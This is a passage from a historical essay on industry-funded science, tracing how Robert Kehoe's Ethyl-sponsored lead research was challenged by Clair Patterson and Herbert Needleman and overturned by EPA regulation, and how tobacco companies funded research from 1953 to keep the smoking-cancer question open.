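The same holds for lead. If a person absorbs 0.03 milligrams a day and excretes one thousandth of their store each day, the store grows until it reaches 30 milligrams, when daily loss equals daily intake. If the person absorbs 0.06 milligrams a day instead, the store settles at 60 milligrams. Real bodies are more complicated, but in them too, someone who measures only intake and output will find a balance in both cases, although one store is twice as large as the other. A balance therefore shows that the store has stopped growing, but Kehoe needed a threshold to judge whether it was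 harmless.

### The threshold

Kehoe set out to find the level of lead at which a doctor could detect its effects in a physical examination. According to Kovarik, the resulting limits for diagnosing lead poisoning were 80 µg/dL of blood for adults and 60 for children, and they stood until 1980. Kehoe gave a higher figure for children in 1966, when he told a Senate subcommittee that infants and very young children had not developed lead poisoning at blood levels below about 80.

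He may have been right about that, given that by lead poisoning he meant an illness with recognisable symptoms, which a person either had or did not have. On that definition, a child whose lead level was too low to cause cramps or convulsions could not have lead poisoning, even if the lead was harming the child in other ways. A researcher who looks only for visible illness will always find a threshold at the point where illness becomes visible. Clinical signs such as abdominal pain and clumsiness typically appear in children at 60 µg/dL or above, according to *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children* (2012), so the official limit for children marked the level at which a doctor could see the damage.

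It also left little room for error. The blood lead levels that can cause severe brain damage in children are only two to three times those that cause no obvious symptoms, according to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* (2005). A poison that causes severe brain damage at one dose and no harm at a third of that dose would be unusual, so the obvious place to look for subtler harm was between those doses.

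Kehoe derived a limit for lead in air of about 100 micrograms per cubic metre from his chamber experiments on volunteers. That is hard to reconcile with what he had told Ethyl in 1947, that a healthy adult could safely take in about half a milligram of lead a day with food. An adult breathes roughly 15 to 20 cubic metres of air a day, which at Kehoe's limit would contain 1.5 to 2 milligrams of lead, three or four times as much. The comparison is rough, because the body keeps only part of the lead it breathes or swallows, and a limit for factory air would apply only during working hours. Even so, the air limit was generous by his earlier standard.

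Both limits came from data on only a few healthy adults. A list attached to the 1947 memorandum shows that in 1946 the work on how much lead people could safely eat and drink involved one subject.

### The public's margin of safety

To show that the public was far below the threshold, the laboratory compared filling-station attendants, tanker crews and garage mechanics who handled leaded gasoline with similar men who handled unleaded gasoline. It reported to the Public Health Service periodically and published detailed results in 1936. Like the government's 1925 study, the comparison was a sensible way to find out whether handling leaded gasoline was dangerous. It could not show how leaded exhaust affected a whole city, because men in the same city breathed the same air whichever gasoline they handled.

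Kehoe also maintained that Cincinnati's air contained no more lead in the 1960s than in the 1930s, despite the growth in traffic. He credited cleaner coal after the Second World War. Needleman points out that the laboratory took a larger share of its early samples than of its later ones at industrial sites, and he thinks this may have been enough to produce the decline. Both explanations could be true, and under either one the figures would not show that cars added little lead.

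In private Kehoe had been less confident. In the 1947 memorandum he warned Ethyl of the "narrowness of the present margin of safety" in the public's absorption of lead. He considered half a milligram a day safe. The average American, he wrote, took in about 0.3 milligrams a day with food and drink, and some people also breathed in about 0.1 milligrams. If lead from the air counts the same as lead from food, those people were at four-fifths of the limit. Since 0.3 was an average, many people must have taken in more with their food and drink.

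Kehoe proposed research on inhaled lead, spread over several years to keep the annual cost moderate and to keep the work from assuming "the character of urgency". He wrote that if the danger proved real, the laboratory would be the first to know and would keep Ethyl fully advised. He added that public health authorities would have to come to the laboratory for information, which would help protect the industry against misguided measures.

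Kehoe may have exaggerated the danger, since he was asking for research money and had a reason to make the problem sound serious. Or he may have meant it, in which case the man who knew most about lead believed that the American public was close to a dangerous intake and saw no need to hurry. He could also have honestly changed his mind later, as the chamber experiments came in. By 1966 he was telling senators that there was no reasonable basis for anxiety about lead in the air. But in 1947 he did not think the public was far below the threshold, and he told Ethyl's executives so.

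### What speaks for Kehoe

Kehoe made an extremely dangerous trade much safer. In 1925 he persuaded Ethyl to sell its concentrate only to refineries, so that filling-station staff no longer mixed it into gasoline by hand. He worked out rules for protective clothing, ventilation, tank cleaning and medical checks, and Ethyl wrote them into every refinery contract. In its *Report, Surgeon General's Ad Hoc Committee on Tetraethyl Lead* (1959), the Public Health Service stated that it knew of no clinical poisoning in the manufacture, mixing or use of the additive since 1926, apart from illnesses and deaths among men who cleaned tanks. That claim covers only recognisable illness, as all such claims did then, but nothing like the Bayway disaster happened again.

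He also seems to have believed what he said. According to Ashe, Kehoe accepted that companies had a right to some secrets, but he insisted on publishing when his work revealed a serious hazard to workers or customers, and he nearly always won the resulting arguments with company lawyers. Campbell adds that the laboratory's staff decided what to publish. This was much better than the earlier arrangement, which had given Ethyl a veto over the Bureau of Mines. Both accounts come from admirers, however, and the rule protected the public only against hazards that Kehoe recognised as serious. Campbell also compares the laboratory's relationship with its sponsors to a physician's with a patient. That model suited the companies, because it meant Kehoe owed his loyalty to them and not to the motorists and pedestrians who breathed the exhaust.

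There is a little evidence that Kehoe held back on another source of lead, paint. In *Using ToxicDocs in the Classroom*, the history student Klara Nedrelow describes letters from an online archive suggesting that he warned about the danger of lead paint to children mostly in private until other doctors had recognised it. A student's reading of a few letters cannot settle the matter.

The strongest defence of Kehoe is that nobody could then have measured the harm that later research found. Most laboratories of the day could not measure even the baseline lead level, because that required a room almost free of lead. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* acknowledges that there was no convincing evidence until 1979 that low exposure reduced children's intelligence. It would be unfair to blame Kehoe for not knowing this in 1950.

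But part of the reason it took so long is that hardly anyone was paid to look. Needleman writes that for about 50 years industry was virtually the only source of money for lead research, and that most of the money went to Kehoe. An individual scientist could reasonably plead ignorance, but that was a poor excuse for a system that had put nearly all the research in one place. Kehoe also spoke with far more certainty than his instruments allowed. He knew that he could detect only visible illness, yet he said that there was no danger when he should have said that he had found no visible illness.

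### How the government came to depend on the laboratory

After the Public Health Service declined to pay for more research in 1926, no other institution did the work on the same scale. In the early 1930s the Bureau of Mines lost the right to accept industrial money for research, and the Public Health Service did not set up a comparable group for testing industrial chemicals until much later. Other scientists were free to measure lead, but they had no sponsor and fell further behind in experience each year. Kehoe once told the president of his university that the laboratory was "the only source of new information" on safe levels of lead. A Public Health Service official later remarked that it was extremely unusual in medicine for one small group to do all the research on a subject.

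This was a data monopoly, in which only the sponsor, or the people it admits, can make the measurements that matter. Such a monopoly does not require secrecy. Anyone could read the 635 publications that Kehoe's laboratory had produced on all subjects by 1965, but outsiders could not check the work against measurements made by someone else.

The government had to rely on this science in 1958, when Ethyl asked for the Surgeon General's advice on raising the maximum amount of additive from 3 to 4 cubic centimetres per gallon. The Public Health Service still had no legal power over the amount. The old limit was voluntary and had never been a health standard, because the 1926 committee had adopted what was then commercial practice.

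The country's exposure had grown greatly since then. In 1926 the average gallon of American gasoline, leaded or not, held 0.03 millilitres of the additive. By 1956 it held 2.32, nearly 80 times as much, and Americans were also driving far more. By Ethyl's own figures, sales of the additive grew from 1 million pounds to 510 million over those 30 years. The 1926 committee had warned about this kind of widespread use.

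The Surgeon General's new committee had five members: two public health officials, the head of an industrial hygiene foundation, and two company employees. William Yant of Mine Safety Appliances had worked on the Bureau of Mines tests in 1924 and had often conferred with Kehoe about them. James Sterner of Eastman Kodak belonged with Kehoe to an informal society of corporate medical directors. These ties do not prove that either man was biased, and in a field this small it would have been hard to find an expert who did not know Kehoe.

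The committee met for two days in January 1959. Representatives of Ethyl and DuPont, including Kehoe, attended on the first day, and those from Ethyl presented a review of the medical evidence. The final report had two sections on health. The Public Health Service presented one, on health and environmental data. The other, on the hygienic aspects of the increase, was the Service's abstract of an industry memorandum.

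In its letter to the Surgeon General, the committee admitted that it could not give a conclusive answer because there was too little medical data. The members called it "regrettable" that nobody had carried out the investigations the 1926 committee had recommended. They wrote that they could have made a more objective decision if researchers had recorded how much lead people carried in 1926 and had kept measuring it. They added that some authorities believed Americans were already close to the tolerable limit of lead absorption.

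Kehoe's laboratory had by then been studying lead for more than 30 years, and Ethyl had paid for much of that work. Yet the committee still lacked the most important information, whether ordinary people were carrying more lead than before. By 1966 even the reason for this gap had become unclear. Campbell wrote in her history of the laboratory that the 1926 committee had recommended further research at the industry's expense, but that committee had asked Congress to pay.

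The members approved the increase anyway, concluding that the available data did not indicate a significantly greater hazard to the public from air pollution. Like the Kehoe rule 34 years earlier, their decision treated missing evidence as a reason to allow the product. They asked the industry to raise the national average by no more than 0.25 cubic centimetres in any year and to keep it at or below 3.2 after five years. They also urged the Public Health Service to start measuring lead in city air and in people without further delay, in collaboration with the companies that made the additive.

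## 1965 to 2021: how the reassurance about lead was overturned

Clair Patterson, the geochemist who challenged Robert Kehoe's account of lead, began studying lead while trying to find the age of the Earth. Uranium decays into lead at a known rate, so a scientist can work out when a crystal formed by measuring how much of each it contains. In 1948, as a graduate student at the University of Chicago, Patterson began developing a way to do this with about a thousandth of the lead that earlier methods needed.

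Patterson and a fellow student, George Tilton, practised on zircon crystals from a granite whose age they already knew. From that age and Tilton's uranium measurements, they could calculate how much lead the crystals should contain, but Patterson kept finding more. In a 1995 interview, he recalled spending years tracing the surplus. He found lead in every industrial product he used and in people's clothes and hair. Testing a suspected source was difficult because the test itself added lead.

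Clair Patterson moved to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1952 and built a laboratory there that kept lead out. His staff worked in gowns and masks, in filtered air, with water and chemicals they had purified of lead. By 1953 he had used lead from a meteorite to date the Earth at about 4.5 billion years. According to *Clair Cameron Patterson* (Tilton, 1998), later work has barely changed the figure.

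Measurements of lead in tuna show how badly contamination could distort an ordinary laboratory's results. A government fisheries laboratory had reported 400 nanograms of lead per gram in fresh tuna and 700 in canned tuna, which suggested that canning less than doubled the lead. In 1980 Dorothy Settle and Patterson reported 0.3 nanograms in fresh tuna and 1,400 in canned, a difference of more than 4,000 times. The two laboratories' figures for canned tuna differed by a factor of two, but the government laboratory's figure for fresh tuna was more than a thousand times higher than Settle and Patterson's. Because contamination had raised the fresh-tuna figure so much, the comparison hid nearly all the lead that came from the solder in the cans.

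### How much lead was natural

Patterson's first evidence of lead pollution came from the sea. In 1962 he and Tsaihwa Chow calculated that people were releasing lead about 80 times as fast as it was settling into ocean sediments. They called the calculation provisional, because much of the data was poor. A year later he and Mitsunobu Tatsumoto reported that surface water held 3 to 10 times as much lead as deep ocean water. Most elements show the opposite pattern, so the lead at the surface had probably arrived recently.

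He could also trace the lead to its source. Lead has several isotopes, or atoms of different weights, and their proportions vary from one ore deposit to another. The proportions were identical in lead from Los Angeles air, San Diego gasoline and snow on a remote slope of Mount Lassen in northern California. They were different in lead that settled on the nearby ocean floor in prehistoric times.

In 1965 Katharine Boucot, who edited the *Archives of Environmental Health*, invited Patterson to write an editorial on lead pollution. He sent a long article instead, "Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man". Most specialists then thought industry had at most roughly doubled the lead around people. Patterson estimated that the average American's body held about 100 times the natural amount of lead. The October 1965 Caltech magazine article *Lead* gives his estimates of how much lead a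 person absorbed each day.

| Source | Natural conditions (micrograms a day) | Modern city (micrograms a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 20 |
| Water | 0.05 | 1 |
| Air | 0.004 | 10 |
| Total | about 1 | 31 |

Smoking a pack and a half of cigarettes a day added another 10 micrograms, because farmers sprayed tobacco with a lead insecticide.

Kehoe had always said that people took in more lead from food than from air, and on these figures he was right. But he treated the lead in food as natural. Patterson argued that much of it also came from industry, from exhaust that settled on crops and from solder in cans.

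Patterson also objected to doctors calling the lead levels they usually found "normal", because the word made an average sound safe. He proposed "typical" for what people now carried and "natural" for what they had carried before industry. The typical American had about 25 µg/dL of lead in the blood, while doctors expected poisoning to begin between 50 and 80. That margin would seem comfortable to someone who thought 25 was natural, but if the natural level was a hundredth of that, there was reason to study what 25 was doing to people.

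In 1965 it was fair to object that Patterson's natural figures were inferences. He had worked them out from the amounts of chemically related metals, such as barium and strontium, in people and their surroundings. Measurements came later. By 1970 he and his colleagues had found more than 100 times as much lead in modern Greenland snow as in snow from before the industrial revolution, with most of the rise in the last century. They also found a smaller rise in Antarctica, which later work with cleaner methods revised down to about twofold. Peruvian skeletons 1,600 years old pointed to a 700- to 1,200-fold increase in the lead people carried, with no change in barium.

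Patterson's estimate implied a natural blood lead level of about 0.25 µg/dL, between the modern estimates of 0.016 and 2 µg/dL. All three imply a far larger increase over natural levels than the doubling most specialists believed in.

### Kehoe's review and Patterson's losses

Boucot asked Kehoe to review the manuscript. In April 1965 he advised her to publish it, so that Patterson could display "his obvious faults" in public. He called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of the field and thought the conclusions so mistaken that someone should face and demolish them. But he also wrote that the issue could not be "swept under the rug", and he praised the article for examining how people had altered the face of the earth. Kehoe thought human bodies had adapted to the extra lead, but Patterson thought a few thousand years was far too short for that.

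Kehoe's advice was good, though he gave it out of scorn, and a reviewer more worried about losing the argument might have tried to block the paper. He also had a point about Patterson's expertise. Patterson knew more than anyone about how much lead there was, but he was not a physician and had not shown that typical levels made anyone ill. He could only suggest that lead might mildly impair the brain at levels too low to cause obvious poisoning.

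Other specialists were just as hostile. One leading toxicologist called the conclusions "rabble rousing". He had just returned from a World Health Organization conference at which 15 countries agreed that lead levels in blood and urine had not changed significantly in 20 years. This did not rebut Patterson, because levels could hold steady for two decades without being natural. Leaded gasoline had been on sale for 40 years, and people had used lead for thousands.

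Needleman describes what happened next from a letter Patterson wrote to him in 1992. Visitors from Ethyl tried, in Patterson's words, to "buy me out through research support" that would produce results favourable to them. He lectured them on how future scientists would show that their product was poisoning people. Afterwards the Public Health Service did not renew a long-standing research contract with him, and neither did the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association. Some Caltech trustees asked his department's chairman to dismiss him.

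Patterson was recalling these events 27 years later, and the timing alone does not prove that Ethyl caused the loss of the contracts. An oil trade association had reason to stop paying a critic of leaded gasoline without prompting from Ethyl. The Public Health Service's decision is harder to interpret, because the agency was also defending its own past judgements on lead.

Patterson's career survived partly because he did not depend on the lead industry. He had a post at Caltech, found other funding, and had built his reputation on the age of the Earth. He did not accept a professorship until 1989, but that was by choice, because he did not think a scientist should aim for tenure. A young toxicologist whose whole career lay in lead research would have had much less protection.

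### The Muskie hearings

In October 1965 Patterson wrote to Edmund Muskie, who chaired the Senate subcommittee on air and water pollution, and offered to testify. The subcommittee heard Kehoe on 8 June 1966 and Patterson a week later.

Before Kehoe spoke, Surgeon General William Stewart told the senators that lower exposures might have subtle but serious effects, especially on children and pregnant women. He said some studies had suggested a link between lead and mental retardation. This was a marked change for his office, which had approved more lead in gasoline only seven years earlier.

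Kehoe maintained that no other air pollution problem had been studied so intensively, with such definitive results. Muskie asked whether doctors agreed that lead did no harm below the level that caused poisoning. Kehoe admitted that few people would be as certain as he was. When Muskie pressed him, he replied, "I have more experience in this field than anyone else alive."

This was probably true, and few people outside his laboratory could check his claims, but Patterson could. He told the senators that figures from the National Air Sampling Network showed lead rising in Cincinnati, where Kehoe had reported a fall. City dwellers had about 17 µg/dL of lead in their blood and people outside the cities about 11, and he attributed the difference to the air. That inference was weaker than his geochemistry, because cities also had more old lead paint.

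Patterson also rejected Kehoe's view that a person either had lead poisoning or did not. He said that the body's response changed continuously with the dose, and that the illness that doctors recognised was one extreme of that response.

Patterson then criticised the Public Health Service for working with the lead industry on a survey of air in three cities. The survey's report did not distinguish natural lead levels from typical ones. When Muskie asked whether making that distinction was a logical approach, Patterson answered, "Not if your purpose is to sell lead."

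### The National Academy's report

The hearings did not settle the science, but Muskie later led the passage of the Clean Air Act of 1970, which gave the federal government the clear power over air pollution that it had lacked in 1925 and 1958. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then paid the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government, for an independent assessment of airborne lead.

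According to Needleman, the Academy's staff chose the committee and its consultants by asking people they knew for names. The consultants included:

- Kehoe and Lloyd Tepper, from the Kettering Laboratory;
- Gordon Stopps and two colleagues, from DuPont;
- Gary Ter Haar, from Ethyl.

Stopps had argued for years that tetraethyl lead was harmless. The committee asked him to write the sections on the health of exposed adults and on the class of compounds that includes tetraethyl lead.

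The Academy left out Patterson; John Goldsmith, who headed epidemiology at California's health department; and Harry Schroeder of Dartmouth, who had studied the effects of low doses across generations of animals. An Academy staff member told a reporter that Goldsmith and Schroeder might have been "disruptive". Needleman overstates when he says that none of the members or consultants had worked on airborne lead, since he lists Chow, Patterson's collaborator, among the consultants.

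Chow himself objected to letting company employees write chapters about their own products, as did Harriet Hardy, an expert on metal poisoning. The staff member in charge replied that members served as individuals, whatever their employer. The reply had some merit, since Kehoe's laboratory and the companies had done most of the work on lead for 40 years, and a committee without their people would have lacked a lot of knowledge. But it does not explain why the Academy trusted company employees to set aside their loyalties and did not trust Goldsmith and Schroeder to behave properly.

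In its 1972 report, the committee found no conclusive evidence that lead in air below 2 micrograms per cubic metre added to the lead in people's blood. American city air had held about 1 microgram in the mid-1960s, so the finding applied to the air most people breathed. The industry advertised the report as a clean bill of health.

The EPA decided not to rely on the report. Kenneth Bridbord and David Hanson, who drafted the agency's rule on leaded gasoline, explain in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009) that so many of the panel's members and contributors had ties to the oil and lead companies that the agency could not treat the analysis as independent.

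In 1978 the Academy appointed Patterson to a second panel on lead. The majority accepted that the average person breathed 10 to 100 times the natural amount of lead, and city dwellers 1,000 to 10,000 times. Patterson thought this was still too timid and added a 78-page dissent.

### The health rule and the court

Bridbord had recently finished medical training and Hanson was in his first full-time job. They write that they got the assignment because nobody else was available, and that many colleagues expected them to fail. Early in 1972 a lobbyist for a maker of lead additives offered Hanson a job at a much higher salary.

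In February 1972 the EPA proposed to limit lead in gasoline so that city air would stay below 2 micrograms per cubic metre. The agency argued that more lead in the air raised the number of people with over 40 µg/dL of lead in their blood, a level at which it interferes with the production of haem, part of the red pigment in blood. The EPA based this link on a single equation by Goldsmith and a colleague. Industry witnesses attacked the equation, and independent scientists also found it weak, because it did not account for other sources of lead.

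The EPA published seven questions about lead, including how dangerous lead in settled dust was to children, and invited scientists to answer them. The replies and new field studies changed the agency's case. Dirt near busy roads contained thousands of parts per million of lead, and researchers from the federal Centers for Disease Control had found that children living near a smelter in El Paso, Texas, had more lead in their blood where the soil and house dust held more. The EPA therefore argued, without relying on the disputed equation, that exhaust settled as dust that small children swallowed, and that reducing lead in gasoline would reduce the lead in children's bodies.

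The agency also chose not to rely on Patterson's findings, although Bridbord and Hanson thought he was probably right. This was partly because the findings were hard to convert into a limit per gallon. The industry had also attacked him so publicly, though without disproving his findings, that a successful court challenge to his work might have brought down the whole rule.

Opposition came from inside the government too. Elliot Richardson, who headed the health department that included the Public Health Service, wrote that there was "no firm evidence" that lead from gasoline harmed the public. Some of the department's doctors had a serious reason for caution, because lead paint was visibly poisoning children and they feared that a campaign against gasoline would draw money and attention away from paint.

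The industry encouraged this concern about paint. *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood* (Mielke, Gonzales and colleagues, 2022) documents that in 1969 the board of the Lead Industries Association resolved to "keep attention focused on old, leaded paint" as the main cause of childhood poisoning. In 1974 two Ethyl employees published a paper attributing nearly all the lead in the dirt around houses to paint. Paint was a real danger, but blaming it also suited Ethyl, which sold gasoline additives.

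The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued to force a decision, and in October 1973 the court gave the EPA 30 days to make one. On 6 December the agency issued its rule, which aimed to cut lead emissions by 60 to 65 per cent by 1980. Ethyl sued, and in January 1975 a panel of three appeals judges set the rule aside as "arbitrary and capricious". The full court upheld the rule in March 1976, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

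In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* the full court held that Congress had meant the Clean Air Act to be precautionary, so the agency did not have to prove actual harm before it acted. This was the opposite of the Kehoe rule, but the burden of proof shifted only partly. The EPA still had to show good reason to think that lead endangered people, and Ethyl never had to show that lead was safe.

### The catalytic converter

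The Clean Air Act had already created a second threat to leaded gasoline, unrelated to lead's toxicity. It required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and two other exhaust pollutants by 90 per cent. GM preferred to do this with the catalytic converter, which cleans exhaust by passing it over platinum, but lead ruins the platinum. The EPA therefore issued a separate rule requiring filling stations to offer practically lead-free gasoline for the cars with converters that went on sale from 1975.

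GM had helped create Ethyl but had sold its share in 1962. By the 1970s, GM needed lead removed from gasoline.

Opponents of the health rule argued that converters made it unnecessary, since lead would disappear as drivers replaced their old cars. Bridbord and Hanson answer that this would have taken too long and that a new engine running on leaded fuel might later have met the pollution limits. They also wanted to give other countries, where cars might not need converters, a health reason to act on lead.

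In 1985, ten years after the first catalytic converters, 40 per cent of American gasoline was still leaded. Federal law prevented Minnesota from banning leaded gasoline, so in 1984 its legislature petitioned Congress for a national ban. Mielke (2018), in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, recalls testifying for the state at a congressional hearing that June. The EPA then cut the limit on lead in gasoline from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.5 in July 1985 and to 0.1 in January 1986. The converter probably made the end of leaded gasoline in the United States inevitable, while the health rules brought it forward by years.

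The industry had warned that the first rule might close as many as 50 refineries. According to Bridbord and Hanson, one small, old refinery closed.

### Needleman's study of children's teeth

When the EPA issued its rule in 1973, nobody had yet shown convincingly that lead harmed the minds of children who seemed healthy. An early warning came in 1943, when a doctor named Randolph Byers reported behaviour problems in 20 children who had been poisoned by lead. Lead industry officials offered him research money and, when he refused it, threatened to sue. Kovarik reports that the research did not continue.

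Herbert Needleman, the paediatrician and psychiatrist who later wrote the history of Patterson's dispute with Kehoe, took up the question in the early 1970s. The level of lead in a child's blood reflects recent exposure, so a test at age seven may miss what happened at age two. Teeth store lead as bones do, so Needleman collected the baby teeth that children shed. He first found that inner-city children had more lead in their teeth than suburban children, although none of the children showed signs of poisoning.

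Needleman and his colleagues then gathered teeth from primary school pupils, 2,500 of them by Kovarik's count, and published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1979. Children with more lead in their teeth scored lower on tests of IQ, speech and language. Every measure of their school performance also fell as lead levels rose.

Poverty was the obvious difficulty, because poor children were more likely to live beside heavy traffic or in houses with peeling paint, and poverty can lower test scores on its own. Needleman's team adjusted for family circumstances and other differences between the children, and the association with lead remained. But researchers can only adjust for what they have measured, so a critic could reasonably ask for more evidence.

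In 1981 the psychologist Claire Ernhart published in *Pediatrics* a critique of Needleman's study, and in 1982 she testified against it before the EPA. The agency reviewed the study and the criticisms and upheld Needleman's findings. This was an ordinary scientific dispute, even if the industry welcomed Ernhart's side of it.

Liza Gross describes the next attack on Needleman in a sympathetic sidebar to Needleman (2008), *The Case of Deborah Rice*. In 1991 Ernhart and another psychologist, who had both been expert witnesses for the makers of tetraethyl lead, accused him of scientific misconduct. The lawyer who filed the complaint with federal officials worked for a firm with links to Ethyl. The University of Pittsburgh, where Needleman taught, began an inquiry and refused his request to hold it in public. He sued, the faculty assembly voted unanimously for open hearings, and 400 scientists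 supported him. In 1992, after two days of public hearings and months of deliberation, the inquiry panel unanimously found no evidence of misconduct.

The verdict cleared Needleman of dishonesty but could not show that his conclusions were right. Researchers in other countries provided better evidence for them by finding the same pattern in other children. Needleman worried that younger scientists might see what he had gone through and choose a different chemical to study.

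### The fall in blood lead

The average blood lead level of American children under six fell from 16.5 µg/dL in the mid-1970s to 3.6 µg/dL by 1996. The share of children aged one to five with more than 10 µg/dL fell by 98 per cent between the late 1970s and around 2000.

Manufacturers were also taking lead out of paint and food cans, but Bridbord and Hanson credit the removal of lead from gasoline with most of the fall in blood lead, mainly because the two fell almost in parallel between 1976 and 1980. In two small Swedish cities, children's blood lead also fell as the country phased out leaded gasoline between 1978 and 1994, then levelled off at about 2 µg/dL. In China, children's blood lead rose until the government banned leaded gasoline in 2000, then fell rapidly. Because these countries phased out leaded gasoline in different years, it is hard to attribute all the declines to some other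 cause.

The phase-out also gave researchers the comparison group that Kehoe had lacked. Before it, almost every American child had a blood lead level above 10 µg/dL, so nobody could compare children above that level with children below it. As levels fell, researchers found harm at lower and lower doses. The level in a child that concerned American health officials dropped from 40 µg/dL in the early 1970s to 25 in 1985 and to 10 soon after 1990. Later studies found effects below 10 as well. Kehoe had given the Senate a figure of about 80 for young children, eight times the official level of the 1990s.

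Nobody can give a comparably firm figure for the damage, because the loss to any one child was usually too small to notice. The World Bank estimated in 1996 that ending leaded gasoline would save more than ten times as much in health care as switching to alternatives would cost. The alternatives it listed included alcohols, which Thomas Midgley had known about in 1922.

The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, but the ban did not cover aircraft, racing cars, farm machinery or boats. Most of the European Union followed in 2000, and by 30 August 2021 every country had stopped using leaded petrol in road vehicles.

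Much of the lead is still in the ground. In London, the isotopes in airborne lead collected between 2014 and 2018 matched those in road dust and topsoil, so lead from old exhaust was still getting into the air nearly two decades after Britain's ban. In 1980 Patterson predicted that such residues would make older American cities "more or less uninhabitable". Mielke thinks later soil studies justified the warning, but data from his own city, New Orleans, suggest that it was too bleak. Mielke and colleagues report that the median lead in the city's soil fell from 99 to 54 milligrams per kilogram over about 15 years, partly because Hurricane Katrina buried contaminated ground under cleaner sediment. Over roughly the same period, the median lead in children's blood fell from 3.6 to 1.2 µg/dL.

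## 1953 to the present: tobacco companies fund research to keep the question open

Robert Kehoe's laboratory could defend leaded gasoline for decades partly because hardly anyone else could measure lead properly. The cigarette companies had no such monopoly on data. Any doctor could ask lung cancer patients how much they smoked, and researchers in Britain, Germany and the United States were already studying the link between smoking and the disease before the Second World War.

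The rate of lung cancer among British men over 45 rose sixfold between 1930 and 1945. At first people thought doctors might just be getting better at diagnosing it. According to *Medicine and the Public*, Sir Ernest Kennaway worked through post-mortem certificates to help rule out occupational and environmental causes, and pointed to cigarettes. But his case rested on correlations, which carried little weight as an explanation at the time. In the United States, two surgeons linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and a study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* confirmed the link in 1950. Mouse experiments in 1953 added laboratory evidence, and newspapers reported them widely.

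### The Frank Statement

In December 1953 the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues, 2024), John Hill, who ran the firm, persuaded them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. By funding research, the companies could give more prominence to scientists who doubted the link between smoking and cancer and keep a controversy going. In its planning notes, the firm identified only one problem, "confidence, and how to establish it".

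On 4 January 1954 the companies and several tobacco growers' and warehouse associations published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" (later transcribed as *Jan. 4, 1954*) in 448 newspapers, which reached an estimated 43 million Americans. The sponsors wrote that respectable doctors had carried out the mouse experiments but that cancer researchers did not regard them as conclusive. They also wrote that lung cancer had many possible causes, that the authorities disagreed about which was to blame, and that nobody had proved cigarettes were among them. Some of those authorities in fact thought the theory that smoking causes cancer might have merit and wanted more research.

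The advertisement also reassured readers that the companies believed their products were "not injurious to health." The companies promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health" through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee. A scientist of "unimpeachable integrity and national repute" would direct the research, with advice from scientists who had no stake in the cigarette business.

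Some of the executives may have meant it. Edwin Jacobs, a lawyer who represented the industry, recalled that many of its officials in 1953 expected the charges to be proved false in time. Officials who expected that would have had good reason to pay for research, but they would have wanted it to study whether smoking causes cancer, because that research could clear cigarettes.

### What the committee paid for

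Hill & Knowlton ran the committee from an office one floor below its own in the Empire State Building, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. The scientific director was Clarence Cook Little, a geneticist and former university president. His associate director, Robert Hockett, had been the first scientific director of the Sugar Research Foundation, which the sugar industry created in 1943 to fund research supporting its position. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* treats his move as a chance for the tobacco companies to learn from the sugar industry, though the move alone doesn't show how much they copied.

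The committee gave grants to university scientists, and its advisers were well respected. But the companies chose the advisers, and nobody known to favour the view that cigarettes cause disease sat on the original board. Board members could also receive the grants they helped to award, and two of them, Richard Bing and Hans Meier, received grants in every year they served. In 1977 even the president of the American Tobacco Company complained that one person was acting as both scientific director and something close to a grantee, which he thought hardly compatible with an objective programme.

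Little's choice of topics mattered more. In a 1955 television interview he promised that if research revealed a cancer-causing agent in cigarettes, the committee would make it public immediately. In 1960 he explained in court that the committee had found none because it had not studied tobacco smoke. He said nobody had proved that smoke caused cancer, and he thought such a study would waste time. He refused to fund animal experiments because he believed they were relevant only to animals. The committee also did not fund epidemiology, the study of disease in whole populations.

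Three years earlier, Little had written that the industry would support research until "direct experimental evidence" proved or disproved the charges. Researchers could not ethically make people smoke for 30 years to see who developed cancer, so the experiments had to use animals. Little had ruled out animal experiments, so no result the committee funded could have met his standard.

When researchers surveyed the committee's grantees in 1989, only one in six said their work had anything to do with smoking and health. Most believed that smoking caused serious and often fatal diseases, but the committee never acknowledged this in four decades. The companies therefore did not need to corrupt the grantees. A biochemist could accept a grant, publish honest work on cells and tell students that cigarettes killed people, while the companies cited the grant as evidence that scientists were still looking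 for the answer. In 1985 R. J. Reynolds was still advertising its support for independent research as a reason to consider the controversy open.

Kehoe had studied the question he was paid to answer, though with a poor baseline and a narrow idea of harm. Little's committee mostly did not study whether smoking caused disease. The research director of Philip Morris admitted in 1970 that the companies were interested in evidence they believed would contradict the claim that it did. Officials of the major companies agreed at a 1978 meeting that the programme was valuable mainly for public relations.

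### The lawyers' projects

The companies renamed the committee the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. From 1966, industry lawyers made many of its funding decisions directly. The pharmacologist Lisa Bero, a long-standing critic of the industry, describes this system in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*. Ordinary grant applications went to the scientific advisers, but some of the "special projects" bypassed them. The lawyers selected these projects and helped design the research and publicise the results. Between 1972 and 1991 the council spent at least $14.6 million on them.

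Law firms that represented the companies also paid scientists directly. The firms funded reviews of published research on subjects such as addiction, and projects on whether genes, stress or low-protein diets might explain illnesses that doctors blamed on smoking. Those were reasonable questions, since smokers may also eat badly or live under strain, and careful researchers have to account for that. But the firms funded the search for other causes while the council avoided studying smoking itself.

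In a 1978 memo, Ernest Pepples, the chief lawyer at Brown & Williamson, listed the uses of the council's research. It had begun as public relations and had met a legal responsibility. It could help the companies respond quickly to anti-smoking groups, and the special projects were meant to find scientists and doctors who might testify for the industry in lawsuits or before legislators.

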